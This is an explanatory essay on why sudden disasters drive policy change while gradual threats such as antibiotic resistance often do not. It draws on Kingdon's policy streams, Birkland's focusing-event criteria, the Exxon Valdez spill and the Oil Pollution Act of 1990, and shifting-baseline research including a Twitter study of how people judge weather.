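# Focusing events, creeping crises and gradual threats that never trigger mobilization

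## What focusing events and creeping crises are

A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare and harmful event, such as an earthquake or an oil spill, that the public and policymakers learn of almost at once and that draws attention to a problem. A creeping crisis is a threat that grows over time in plain view, occasionally causes smaller incidents, and never gets an adequate response. Political scientists have used the concept of focusing events since the 1980s to explain how problems reach the government's agenda. Crisis researchers developed the concept of creeping crises around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

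Societies can redirect law, money and behaviour on a very large scale, but they often seem to do so only after something has alarmed them. This raises the question of what happens when a threat never alarms them. Antibiotic resistance may be such a threat, and so may gradual disempowerment, a hypothesized process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

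### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The term "focusing event" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he tried to explain why some issues come up for decision in the United States and others do not, drawing largely on interviews with people in health care and transportation policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his answer, which divides policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that somebody is already offering as solutions. The politics stream covers the partisan make-up of government, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", meaning what elected officials believe the public wants.

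Each stream develops largely independently of the others. Change becomes possible when they meet in a policy window, a short period when a pressing problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. People who push a favoured proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, wait for a window or try to open one. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) still draws on Kingdon to examine why some policy ideas succeed and others fail.

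Policymakers learn about problems in several ways. One is through indicators, which are statistics that track a problem, such as the unemployment rate or the number of cases of a disease. Another is through feedback, which is what officials learn from evaluating existing programmes. Kingdon thought that these are often not enough, and that a problem may need "a little push to get the attention of people in and around government". A focusing event can provide that push.

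Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover crises, disasters, policymakers' personal experiences and symbols that catch on. One such symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper marked as work in progress, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) proposes dropping symbols and personal experience from the concept, since neither happens at a definite time and place. He keeps Kingdon's point that an event has to connect with ideas already in circulation, and that it has more effect when a similar event has just happened. In Kingdon's interviews with transportation experts, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision at San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago.

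### What makes an event a potential focusing event

Birkland narrowed the concept of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). He was comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so he needed criteria that researchers could apply to each event.

A focusing event must be sudden. A plane crash comes with no warning and a hurricane with a few days' warning, so people discover the problem all at once. The event must also be relatively rare, unlike harms that everybody has learned to expect.

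A focusing event must do harm or reveal "the possibility of future harms". The second half of this criterion covers accidents like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which by all accounts killed nobody and did no visible damage. It also leaves room for argument. The nuclear industry, for example, presented Three Mile Island to Congress as a success in which redundant safety systems had worked.

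A focusing event must harm, or be liable to harm, a definable area or "community of interest". Birkland's work on aviation shows why it matters that the harm is concentrated. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but one plane crash can kill many people at once in one place, while road deaths are spread across many places and times. Aviation therefore produces focusing events far more often than driving does.

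Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". Officials and industries then have no chance to keep the problem within a small circle of specialists.

Birkland calls an event with these features a *potential* focusing event because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw. He looked for its effects over the following two years. The word also avoids a circular definition. If an event counted as focusing only once it had changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition. Birkland's definition uses features that an observer can check on the day, so an event can meet it and still have no effect. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters have little effect.

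### COVID-19 and the speed of indicators

Disease outbreaks fit these criteria badly, because cases mount over weeks or months. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, assessed COVID-19 against each criterion from the standpoint of US policymakers. They judged the pandemic rare but not sudden. China reported a cluster of respiratory infections on 31 December 2019, the first US case followed on 20 January, and the first known community spread in the country came in late February. The pandemic was plainly harmful, and new harms kept emerging. It did not meet the criterion of concentration, because it was global, or that of simultaneous discovery, because officials knew about the virus before the public did.

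The last verdict is the weakest of the four. The Food and Drug Administration issued emergency testing protocols on 4 January, *The New York Times* carried its first report on 6 January, and the Centers for Disease Control activated its incident management structure on 7 January. These dates are only days apart. The better evidence is that wide coverage began only in February and March, and most Americans probably were not worried about the virus at all before then.

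On this scoring, COVID-19 fully met one criterion and half met another, but it still dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* over 103 quarters, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They compared these counts with worldwide case numbers for COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian influenza and swine influenza. Of the five diseases, COVID-19 had the strongest association with both counts. The data cover only about nine months of the pandemic, which is too short a period to show how long the attention lasted.

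DeLeo and colleagues propose that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum. When an indicator climbs fast enough, people stop following separate cases and treat them as one event. Attention to COVID-19, for example, gathered around milestones such as 100,000 cases or 100,000 deaths. The researchers therefore sort crises by how quickly the indicators accumulate and how long the effects last.

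| Indicators accumulate | Effects last | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | Weeks to a couple of months | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention from US policymakers |
| Gradually | Several months or longer | H5N1 avian influenza | Time to prepare, mostly by adjusting existing policy |
| Rapidly | Weeks to a couple of months | Most natural disasters; SARS in 2003 | Strong attention that fades before much learning |
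| Rapidly | Several months or longer | COVID-19 | Several policy windows, with relief ahead of reform |

Avian influenza is the most relevant case for gradual threats. The virus never acquired the ability to spread through the air among people, and no pandemic came. US policymakers still revisited how the government organizes for health emergencies and the liability laws for vaccines. So governments sometimes act before disaster strikes, but these policymakers had a familiar catastrophe in mind, a flu pandemic, and the case counts were a direct warning of it. They prepared for the hazard but did little about its sources.

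The typology also covers a short time scale. "Gradual" means several months or a few years, which is right for outbreaks, but the typology includes no example of a threat that builds over decades.

### The definition of a creeping crisis

Work on creeping crises starts at the slower end of the range. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) offers a working definition of a creeping crisis. The threat endangers values that most of a society holds, or the systems that keep people alive, and it develops across both time and space. Precursor events foreshadow it, as forest fires and unusually warm summers do for climate change. In this definition, political and public attention to the threat varies, and authorities address it "impartially or insufficiently".

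"Impartially" in the last phrase is almost certainly a slip for "partially". The definition makes sense only with that reading, because impartiality is not a fault in an authority. The three researchers repeated the definition word for word in 2021, but in the same place they also described the response as partial or insufficient.

The definition builds on an older classification, published by 't Hart and Boin in 2001, that sorts crises by how fast they begin and end. A "fast-burning" crisis begins and ends fast; the Cuban missile crisis is the textbook case. A "long shadow" crisis begins fast and ends slowly, a "cathartic" one builds slowly and ends fast, and a "slow-burning", or creeping, one builds and ends slowly. Boin and colleagues put COVID-19 in this last group, whereas DeLeo and colleagues class it as rapid accumulation, because they date its start differently. The crisis developed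 over years if it began when experts first predicted a pandemic, but it took only about ten weeks to dominate everything else if it began with the first cluster of cases.

Boin and colleagues also distinguish creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty or congested roads, which are familiar and whose size people have some idea of. A creeping crisis is new and uncertain, and it could mobilize a whole society if people recognized the threat.

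The definition of a creeping crisis has a problem that Birkland's definition of a focusing event does not, because it includes the outcome. A gradual threat that governments deal with in time drops out of the category, so a list of creeping crises will always look like a list of failures, and nobody can use it to find out how often gradual threats go unanswered. That would require a list that also includes gradual threats on which authorities acted, such as the thinning of the ozone layer.

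### The growth of a threat and the growth of attention

Boin and colleagues treat the development of a threat and the attention it gets as separate variables, and either can change without the other. In the 1980s AIDS killed people in the United States for years while politicians did not speak of it. The Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands experts had warned for years about organized crime and its money. Politicians made it a priority after a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a crown witness, in front of his Amsterdam house on 18 September 2019. Hudson's death drew attention to AIDS but did not make the epidemic more dangerous, and much the same holds for Wiersum's killing and the Dutch gangs.

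Attention can also fall while the threat keeps growing. Authorities may deal competently with a symptom, and the public relaxes even though the underlying process continues. Attention differs between audiences as well. Experts may have worried for a decade about something that newspapers have barely mentioned and ministers would prefer to leave to their successors.

Part of the problem is administrative. *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management* (Boin and Lodge, 2019) describes a gap between risk managers and crisis managers. Risk managers handle defined threats with fairly low uncertainty and no urgency, while crisis managers handle emergencies, where both are high. A creeping crisis combines high uncertainty with no urgency. Risk managers cannot define it well enough to calculate anything, and crisis managers do not take it on because it has not yet crossed their threshold.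 A politician who calls it a crisis also takes a risk, because they become responsible for it and may be asked why nobody acted earlier.

Mobilization, as distinct from attention or concern, is a sustained redirection of law, money or behaviour against a threat. (Policy scholars also use the word more narrowly for the organizing of interest groups, as Birkland (1998) does in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*.) Boin and colleagues write, "Attention is one thing, but what really counts is a response." School shootings in the United States, for example, take up a great deal of the agenda, but DeLeo and colleagues note that policy change does not often follow.

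Governments can also pass new laws in a crisis without mobilizing against the underlying threat. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020, including an $8.3 billion public health package and a $2 trillion relief act. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with stimulus, testing, care and looser rules for existing programmes, and that none was designed to prevent another pandemic.

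### Salience, attributable cause and substitutes

To explain why some threats draw mobilization while others draw only attention, or not even that, the literature suggests checking three conditions: whether the threat is salient, whether it has an attributable cause, and whether people have a substitute for whatever produces it. These conditions come from separate bodies of work, and none of the studies discussed so far tests them together, so they are a frame for comparing cases rather than an established law. Hindsight can distort the comparison, because once a government has acted it is easy to decide that the cause must have been clear all along. A fair comparison looks at what people knew, and what alternatives they had, before the government responded.

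Salience is how readily the public and decision-makers notice a threat and keep it in mind. Keeping it in mind is harder than noticing it. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which a domestic problem suddenly becomes prominent, holds attention briefly, and fades from view while still largely unsolved. In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition exists and may alarm some experts, but the public has not taken it up. The second stage combines "alarmed discovery" with enthusiasm about solving the problem quickly. In the third, people realize what significant progress would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth, and by the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue is no longer the centre of attention. Downs observed that conditions are usually worse before the public notices them than when it does, so severity alone does not start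 the cycle.

A short burst of public attention can be enough if somebody uses it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested Downs's idea on American government, found that organizational activity peaks during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. Laws and agencies that date from such a peak can outlast it, and Birkland is more hopeful than Downs on this point. A gradual threat has trouble reaching the second stage of Downs's cycle, alarmed discovery. If each year is only slightly worse than the last, there may be no particular day on which anyone makes that discovery.

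An attributable cause is one people can tie to an identifiable product, practice or actor, so they know what to change and whom to hold responsible. In a 1989 article in Political Science Quarterly, the political scientist Deborah Stone called competing accounts of where a harm comes from "causal stories". *Developing Causal Stories*, a college textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists the four kinds she distinguishes. In an accidental story, the harm comes from fate or luck, as with a hurricane, and nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm, such as a company that chose profit over pollution control. In a mechanical story, the harm comes from people or machines carrying out someone else's design. In an inadvertent story, the harm is an unforeseen or careless side effect of something people did for other reasons.

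Which story people accept matters a great deal politically, because they tend to answer an accident with relief but want rules and penalties when someone is to blame. For many gradual threats, the strongest story available is that the harm is inadvertent. It is a by-product of something useful that millions of people do, and each of them contributes at most a trace.

A sudden event can draw great attention and still leave its cause in dispute. Birkland once thought that such events made the cause plain, but he withdrew that view in the 2019 paper. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, the press and Congress blamed guns, music, video games, lax parents, uninvolved communities and underfunded prevention programmes. Congress then legislated where it had the power to, mainly on harsher penalties and money for school security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed the Patriot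 Act well before any commission had studied how the hijackers succeeded, and the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. Suddenness can even blur responsibility. DeLeo and colleagues, drawing on Stone, point out that officials can shift the blame from human failure to chance if they can claim that nobody could have foreseen the event.

A substitute is an alternative that lets people give up the harmful thing without more expense or hardship than they will accept. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader point with the phrase "no solution, no problem", which Boin and colleagues quote when they explain why a shared sense of crisis takes so long to form. People are slow to call something a problem when they can see nothing to do about it. Kingdon's scheme also requires a solution, because a policy window does not help anyone who has no proposal ready.

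Boin and colleagues argue that a society may recognize a creeping crisis and choose to live with it, because too many people depend on what causes it. Their examples include cheap antibiotics, big data, free movement and cars that burn carbon fuels. The known solution to each is to have less of it, but few people want that, and it doesn't give them a substitute. An easy remedy for the symptoms can make matters worse, because it removes the occasional shock that might have pushed people to look for an alternative.

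## The Exxon Valdez spill: how a sudden disaster changes law

Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground on Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. It was the largest spill in the United States up to that time. Congress had been trying since 1975 to write a comprehensive law on who pays for oil spills, without success. Seventeen months after the accident, President George H.W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

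People around the sound had dreaded a tanker disaster since oil companies proposed the Alaskan pipeline in the late 1960s, though many had come to discount the risk, according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990). Tankers carrying Alaskan crude had crossed the sound safely more than 8,700 times in twelve years, according to the commission's *Details about the Accident* (1990). The commission found that government and industry had grown complacent over those years and neglected prevention. This gradual decline in precautions drew no response comparable to the one that followed the sudden spill.

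### Fourteen years of failed bills

*Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) gives the fullest history of the earlier bills, covering fourteen years of work on them. Jones had a stake in the bills because he had sponsored them as a member, and later chairman, of the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee.

Congress had legislated on oil spills before. After the *Torrey Canyon* tanker fouled British and French coasts in 1967 and an offshore well blew out near Santa Barbara in 1969, it made spillers liable for cleanup costs up to a limit and set up a federal cleanup fund. Separate laws on the Alaskan pipeline, deepwater ports and offshore drilling then added their own funds and limits, and states passed their own laws. By June 1989 the general federal fund held $7.3 million. Donaldson (1992), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, explains that an 1851 law still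 in force let shipowners limit their liability to the value of the vessel after the accident plus its pending freight, and a wrecked ship may be worth very little.

The bills Jones supported would have replaced this patchwork with one system. Spillers would be liable up to a limit, regardless of fault. A fund paid for by the oil industry would cover claims above the limit and claims from spills that nobody could trace. The House passed a version in five Congresses and the Senate passed one twice, but they never agreed on a text.

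Their main disagreement was over preemption, or whether the federal law should override state liability laws and state cleanup funds. Supporters of preemption, like the industry, wanted one predictable set of rules. States with stricter laws wanted to keep them. The House generally favoured some preemption, while a 1986 Senate bill from George Mitchell of Maine would have overridden no state law and set no limit on ships' liability. Other obstacles included opposition from the Reagan administration between 1981 and 1984, but the dispute over preemption outlasted them.

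Much of the eventual law therefore existed before the spill. Jones introduced H.R. 1465, the bill that became the Act, on 16 March 1989, eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Wallenberg (1991) reports in *Great Expectations* that Representative Robert Davis of Michigan urged Congress at the time to act before a major spill occurred. Congress had also enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel in 1986 to finance a compensation fund. The tax was to take effect once Congress passed the rest of the scheme.

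### From the spill to the Act

The Senate passed its bill in August 1989. The old dispute continued in the House, where Jones's committee had voted 26 to 16 in June for his amendment to preempt state liability laws.

On 8 November the full House reversed that decision, voting 279 to 143 to let states keep their own, stricter laws and 213 to 207 to remove the limits on liability in cases of negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* suggested that the industry had lost influence because of the damage from the spill and the Bush administration's new emphasis on the environment. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the president to veto the bill if it reached him in that form. The House passed the whole bill the next day by 375 to 5.

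Negotiators from the two chambers then took until 26 July 1990 to agree on a final text. Preemption had returned as an issue in another form, because the House version would have implemented two international treaties on compensation for tanker spills. Mitchell, by then the Senate majority leader, argued that the treaties were meant to preempt federal and state law (Los Angeles Times, 1990). In June, the trade journalist Patrick Crow saw little progress but thought that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push lawmakers to agree (Crow, 1990, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*). The final text left the treaties out. The Senate approved it by 99 to 0 and the House by 360 to 0.

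The fourteen-year deadlock over state law ended with one side winning, not with the compromise that the unanimous votes suggest. Jones lost on the point he had won in committee five months before the House vote.

### What the Act required

The Act combined old proposals with measures that the earlier compensation bills had not focused on. The main provisions appear in the July 1990 congressional briefing attached to the EPA's *Oil Spill Bill* (1990). The Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S.* (1990) describes the change in shipowners' liability.

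| Subject | Before the spill | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's general liability limit | $150 per gross ton | $1,200 per gross ton for tankers, with higher minimum sums |
| Compensation fund | Several small funds; a tax for a larger one enacted but dormant | Up to $1 billion per spill, from a tax of 5 cents a barrel |
| State liability laws | In force, but most House bills would have overridden some of them | States keep them and may add to them |
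| Tanker design | Double hulls under study since the 1970s | Double hulls required on tankers, phased in to 2015 |
| Emergency planning | A national plan for spills | Shippers must also plan for a worst-case spill |

For a tanker of 50,000 gross tons, the general limit on liability rose from $7.5 million to $60 million. The limit does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent, committed wilful misconduct or broke a federal safety rule. Spillers must pay for lost earnings and damage to natural resources as well as cleanup.

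Bush signed the Act with reservations. In his signing statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), he regretted the loss of the treaties and worried that large shippers would leave the trade to small companies with too few assets to pay for a cleanup. Liability rules work only against a spiller that can pay. Exxon could pay, and by mid-1989 it had spent over $200 million on the cleanup without drawing on the pipeline fund. The Act's compensation scheme was designed mainly for spills where the spiller can't pay.

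### A visible harm, a named company and an imperfect remedy

The spill was salient because the harm was easy to photograph and remained visible on the shore long enough to hold people's attention. NOAA, the federal agency for the oceans and atmosphere, credits images of oil-coated birds and sea otters, and of workers trying to clean rocky beaches, with moving the country and Congress.

The cause was more complicated than the public story. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed a fatigued third mate who failed to manoeuvre the ship properly, a captain impaired by alcohol, Exxon's failure to provide a fit captain and a rested crew, the Coast Guard's traffic control, and poor pilot services. Congress did not have to settle how much each contributed before it passed a liability rule. Strict liability requires only identifying whose ship the oil came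 from, which was easy in this case because the ship carried Exxon's name. The Act also addressed some of the specific findings, with drug and alcohol testing for crew and a better traffic system for Valdez.

Double hulls were a ready remedy, but they did not fit this accident well. A double-hulled tanker has a second skin separated from the outer one by an empty space, so a minor grounding may not reach the cargo. In a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1989), a Coast Guard official estimated that a double bottom would probably have reduced the spill by 25 to 60 per cent. Henry Marcus, who chaired a National Research Council study of tanker design, said in the Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* that the impact would have punctured both hulls. Both judgements can be right, because a ship with two punctured hulls may still spill less oil than a ship with one. The safety board considered recommending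 double hulls for all tankers but decided that the facts of the case did not justify it.

Congress required double hulls anyway. Advocates had a design that shipyards already knew how to build, and the disaster made people want safer ships. In Kingdon's terms, the spill opened a policy window for an existing proposal. A proposal adopted this way need not be the best response to what went wrong.

Double hulls were also an acceptable substitute. Double-hulled ships made up 4 per cent of the world's tanker fleet in 1990, according to the National Academies' *Executive Summary* of a later study of the Act, so most of the fleet had to change. But Congress gave owners until 2015, and until then some single-hulled ships could use deepwater ports and offshore transfer areas. An industry spokesman quoted in the congressional briefing objected to the cost but thought shippers could meet the schedule.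 The public did not have to use less oil, and the new tax was a few cents a barrel.

### Birkland's comparison of four kinds of disaster

Birkland compared oil spills with nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes to find out whether different disasters change politics in the same way. He used testimony at congressional hearings as a record of the debate, and coded each witness's main subject, type of organization and attitude to existing policy. He could then see whether an event changed what Congress heard about, and from whom.

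His 1998 article used this evidence to study how interest groups mobilize. If groups that want change gain ground after an event, their witnesses should appear more often and the testimony should become more critical of current policy. The measure is useful because Congress keeps records of hearings over decades, but it is indirect because committees choose their witnesses. A change in the witness list may reflect whom a chairman wanted to hear as much as which groups had organized.

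The four types differed in the harm they did and in which groups were prepared to use them politically. In oil politics, environmental groups faced a well-organized industry, and a large spill gave the environmentalists visible damage to point to. Nuclear power also had organized groups on both sides, but Three Mile Island caused no comparable visible damage. Birkland concluded that its intangible effects brought less concrete results in an arena that was already highly polarized. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could each interpret the accident to fit their existing beliefs.

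Earthquakes and hurricanes make a better comparison, because both are natural disasters that destroy homes and public buildings. No mass movement campaigns about either, and the political scientist Peter May called such areas "policies without publics". Earthquakes do, however, have an organized group of specialists. Seismologists and engineers had helped to win a federal programme for reducing earthquake losses in 1977, and they came to hearings after earthquakes with proposals for research, building standards and preparation. Those hearings therefore dealt heavily with mitigation, which means measures taken before an earthquake to reduce the damage.

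No group as influential as the earthquake specialists asked Congress for hurricane mitigation. Officials from the damaged areas asked for help with rebuilding, and the hearings dealt mainly with relief. A hurricane can therefore get as much attention as an earthquake, or more, without leading to better protection against the next one. The contrast suggests that a sudden, damaging disaster produces preventive policy only if people were already working on prevention.

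Organized groups also fight over how significant an event is. Groups that want change try to expand it by presenting it as evidence of a wider failure and bringing more people into the dispute. Supporters of current policy try to contain it by treating it as a freak accident or as proof that safeguards work. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Representative George Miller of California called it "a national environmental insult to the American people", presenting an Alaskan accident as everybody's concern. The Petroleum Institute argued instead that the House bill would harm responsible shippers.

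The argument also spread from shipping to drilling. Shortly before the spill, a Senate committee had voted to allow oil leasing in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. By April, Wallenberg reports, the spill had considerably slowed that plan and perhaps killed it. Opponents of drilling gained from the spill, although a tanker accident is not direct evidence about the safety of drilling on land.

### Testing the claim that disasters cause reform

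School shootings get a lot of attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues, drawing partly on work by Lawrence and Birkland (2004), attribute this to deep conflict over the issue. Each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solution, partly to crowd out its opponents, so more attention brings more rival explanations. The oil dispute was narrower because nearly all members of Congress accepted that spillers should pay, though they disagreed bitterly about state law.

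A single event may also be the wrong thing to study. O'Donovan's research (2017), as DeLeo and colleagues summarize it, found that one-off disasters tend not to open policy windows. Windows open as experience with a problem accumulates, and the experience of nearby jurisdictions can count too. Someone studying a reform would therefore look for smaller disasters in the months before it, because the largest may get the credit for a law that several smaller ones helped to pass.

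The Oil Pollution Act fits that account. On 23 and 24 June 1989, ships spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in Galveston Bay. According to NOAA's figures in *30 Years Ago*, the three spills totaled about 850,000 gallons, less than a tenth of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But they affected new places with their own members of Congress. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimous vote to public concern about these spills as well as the Alaskan one. More spills followed during the negotiations, including one of 5.1 million gallons from the *Mega Borg* in the Gulf of Mexico in June 1990.

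*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article subtitled "Legislation in the wake of a crisis", describes a familiar pattern of disasters leading to laws. Toxic waste at Love Canal led to the Superfund law, the chemical disaster at Bhopal led to a law on emergency planning and the public's right to know, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to the Oil Pollution Act. Because this list includes only disasters that led to laws, it doesn't show how often disasters lead to reform, and it can make the link look stronger than it is.

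Starting with laws and looking backwards for a disaster creates a selection problem, because researchers will usually find one, especially in a field where accidents are common. To learn whether disasters make reform more likely, they also need to study disasters that no law followed and laws that passed without a disaster. Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event help because they do not depend on whether a law followed.

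Jones's history covers some of the missing cases, in which large spills did not lead to a comprehensive law. In December 1976 the *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons of oil. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well in the Bay of Campeche, off Mexico, began leaking in 1979 and released at least 125 million. Both chambers of Congress passed bills in this period, but Love Canal drew attention away from oil. Supporters attached their oil provisions to the Superfund bill in 1980, and negotiators dropped them from the final version.

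The two largest of these spills happened abroad, which may explain some of the difference. That explanation fits the *Argo Merchant* less well, since it grounded 27 miles from an American island and spilled nearly as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The House responded within nine months, passing a bill by 322 to 59. The Senate passed its own version only ten days before the session ended, with preemption still unresolved.

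In 1990 the same Congress also passed the first comprehensive changes to the Clean Air Act in thirteen years. Wallenberg traces them through a proposal from Bush and long negotiations with the Senate, with no single disaster behind them. Bush had campaigned on the environment in 1988, which probably helped both laws. There is still a strong case that the *Exxon Valdez* spill changed the terms of the Oil Pollution Act, because the House abandoned preemption afterward. It is much harder to say whether Congress would have passed a weaker law within a few years without the spill.

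The response to a later spill also suggested that new laws do not follow disasters automatically. In 2010, after an even larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Mulkern reported for the news service Greenwire that Congress was struggling to agree on a response. People involved in the 1990 law told her that Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups had all agreed then that some legislation was necessary, but that passing it had still taken almost a year and a half.

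## Experiments on how people perceive slow change

The *Exxon Valdez* spill happened on a known night, so anyone could compare the shore before and after it. A slow decline has no such date, so to notice it, people have to choose an earlier state to compare with the present. How much change they see depends on which state they choose. Researchers have begun to measure that choice, mostly by studying how people judge the weather.

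The popular story of the boiling frog, used to illustrate how people fail to notice slow change, is false. In it, a frog that lands in boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that heats slowly stays until it dies. In The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007), the zoologist Victor Hutchison calls the story "definitely an urban myth". A frog that lands in boiling water dies. Frogs control their body temperature by moving around, and when experimenters warm the water by about 1°C a minute, the frogs grow restless and jump out if they can.

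A few German physiologists did report that frogs stayed in slowly heated water. In two experiments by Carl Fratscher in 1875, the water took more than two hours to reach about 37°C, and the frogs stopped breathing without trying to escape. They died well below the boiling point. Modern tests have heated the water faster, so they do not exactly replicate his. Researchers still use the phrase "boiling frog effect" to describe how people respond to gradual change, but their evidence does not depend on how frogs behave.

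### Shifting baselines

The scientific version of the idea comes from fisheries. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly published a short essay in the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* on what he called the "shifting baseline syndrome". He recalls in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that he wrote it quickly to fill the space left when another author failed to deliver a one-page piece. The landscape architect Ian McHarg had similarly compared modern landscapes with ancient ones in 1969, but Pauly coined the name and made the argument about fish.

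Pauly argued that fisheries scientists tend to treat the size of the fish stock at the start of their own careers as natural and measure change against that baseline. The stock is smaller by the time the next generation starts work, and that smaller stock becomes the new baseline. Each generation can correctly measure the losses of its own time and still miss most of the decline. This can happen without anyone forgetting anything, because the newcomers never saw the earlier stock.

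Fishers of different ages show a similar pattern. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, and few young fishers realized that large species had ever been common. The comparison is somewhat biased, because older fishers have had more days on which to make a record catch, and fishers may remember their catches as larger than they were. Those biases alone seem unlikely to produce a 25-fold difference.

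### A worked example

Suppose a quantity falls by 3 per cent a year, and each observer compares it only with its level five years earlier. After five years the quantity stands at 0.97⁵, or 85.9 per cent, of its starting level, so the observer sees a loss of 14.1 per cent. An observer in any later year sees the same percentage loss, even in year 30, when about 60 per cent of the original quantity has gone.

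| Year | Level | Loss against five years earlier | Loss since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – |
| 5 | 85.9 | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 10 | 73.7 | 14.1% | 26.3% |
| 15 | 63.3 | 14.1% | 36.7% |
| 20 | 54.4 | 14.1% | 45.6% |
| 25 | 46.7 | 14.1% | 53.3% |
| 30 | 40.1 | 14.1% | 59.9% |

If a quantity falls by a fraction *r* each year, someone who compares it with its level *k* years earlier sees the same loss every year, 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ. The total loss since the start, 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ after *t* years, keeps growing.

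An observer who counts units instead of percentages would be misled even more. The level drops by 14.1 units in the first five years but by only 6.6 in the last five, so the decline seems to be slowing.

Random variation makes the short comparison even worse. A single year 17 per cent above the trend would hide the five-year loss, and the observer would conclude that nothing had changed. To hide the 30-year loss, a year would have to be about two and a half times the trend.

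### How quickly unusual weather stops drawing comment

The five-year memory in the example is close to an estimate from real data. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter to study what people treat as normal weather. They reasoned that people comment on weather they find unusual, so the number of posts about the weather can measure how remarkable a given temperature is.

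The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They classified a tweet as being about weather if it contained any word from a fixed list, and checked this classification by hand on 6,000 tweets. They then matched the tweets to temperature records for each county and week of the year, using the 1981–1990 average as a reference.

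The tweets cover less than three years, so Moore and colleagues could not follow the same people as they got used to a changed climate. Instead, they compared places and seasons in which temperatures had changed by different amounts. For example, one county's Januaries might have warmed a good deal since the 1980s while its Octobers had not. Their statistical model related the number of weather tweets in a county each week to that week's temperature and to the county's temperatures in the same week over the previous 15 years. It adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, regional seasons and nationwide changes from year to year.

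People commented more on weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off quickly. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the reference drew extra comment at first, but not in counties where that week had been as cold for more than five years in a row. In hot and humid conditions the extra comment faded even faster, though the estimates there are less precise. The result for heat is also less robust. Adding less humid places shrank the initial effect and made the uncertainty large, perhaps because this brought in hot states such as Texas and Arizona, where many people have air conditioning.

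People might stop mentioning extreme temperatures because they have adapted and no longer suffer from them, or because they suffer as much as before but are no longer surprised. To tell these explanations apart, Moore and colleagues used software to score the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. Mood was worse in extreme cold and in humid heat, and it was still worse after five to ten years of repeated exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature. The study supports the second explanation, at least for mood. It also suggests that how much people complain about a slow change is a poor measure of how much it hurts them.

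From these estimates the researchers worked out a baseline, meaning the temperature that people seem to expect. It is a weighted average of the temperatures two to eight years earlier:

expected temperature in year *y* = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)

Here *T* is the temperature in a given year, and the weights *w* add up to one. Each weight reflects how strongly a past year's temperature offsets the effect of the current year's. Temperatures from two to four years earlier matter most.

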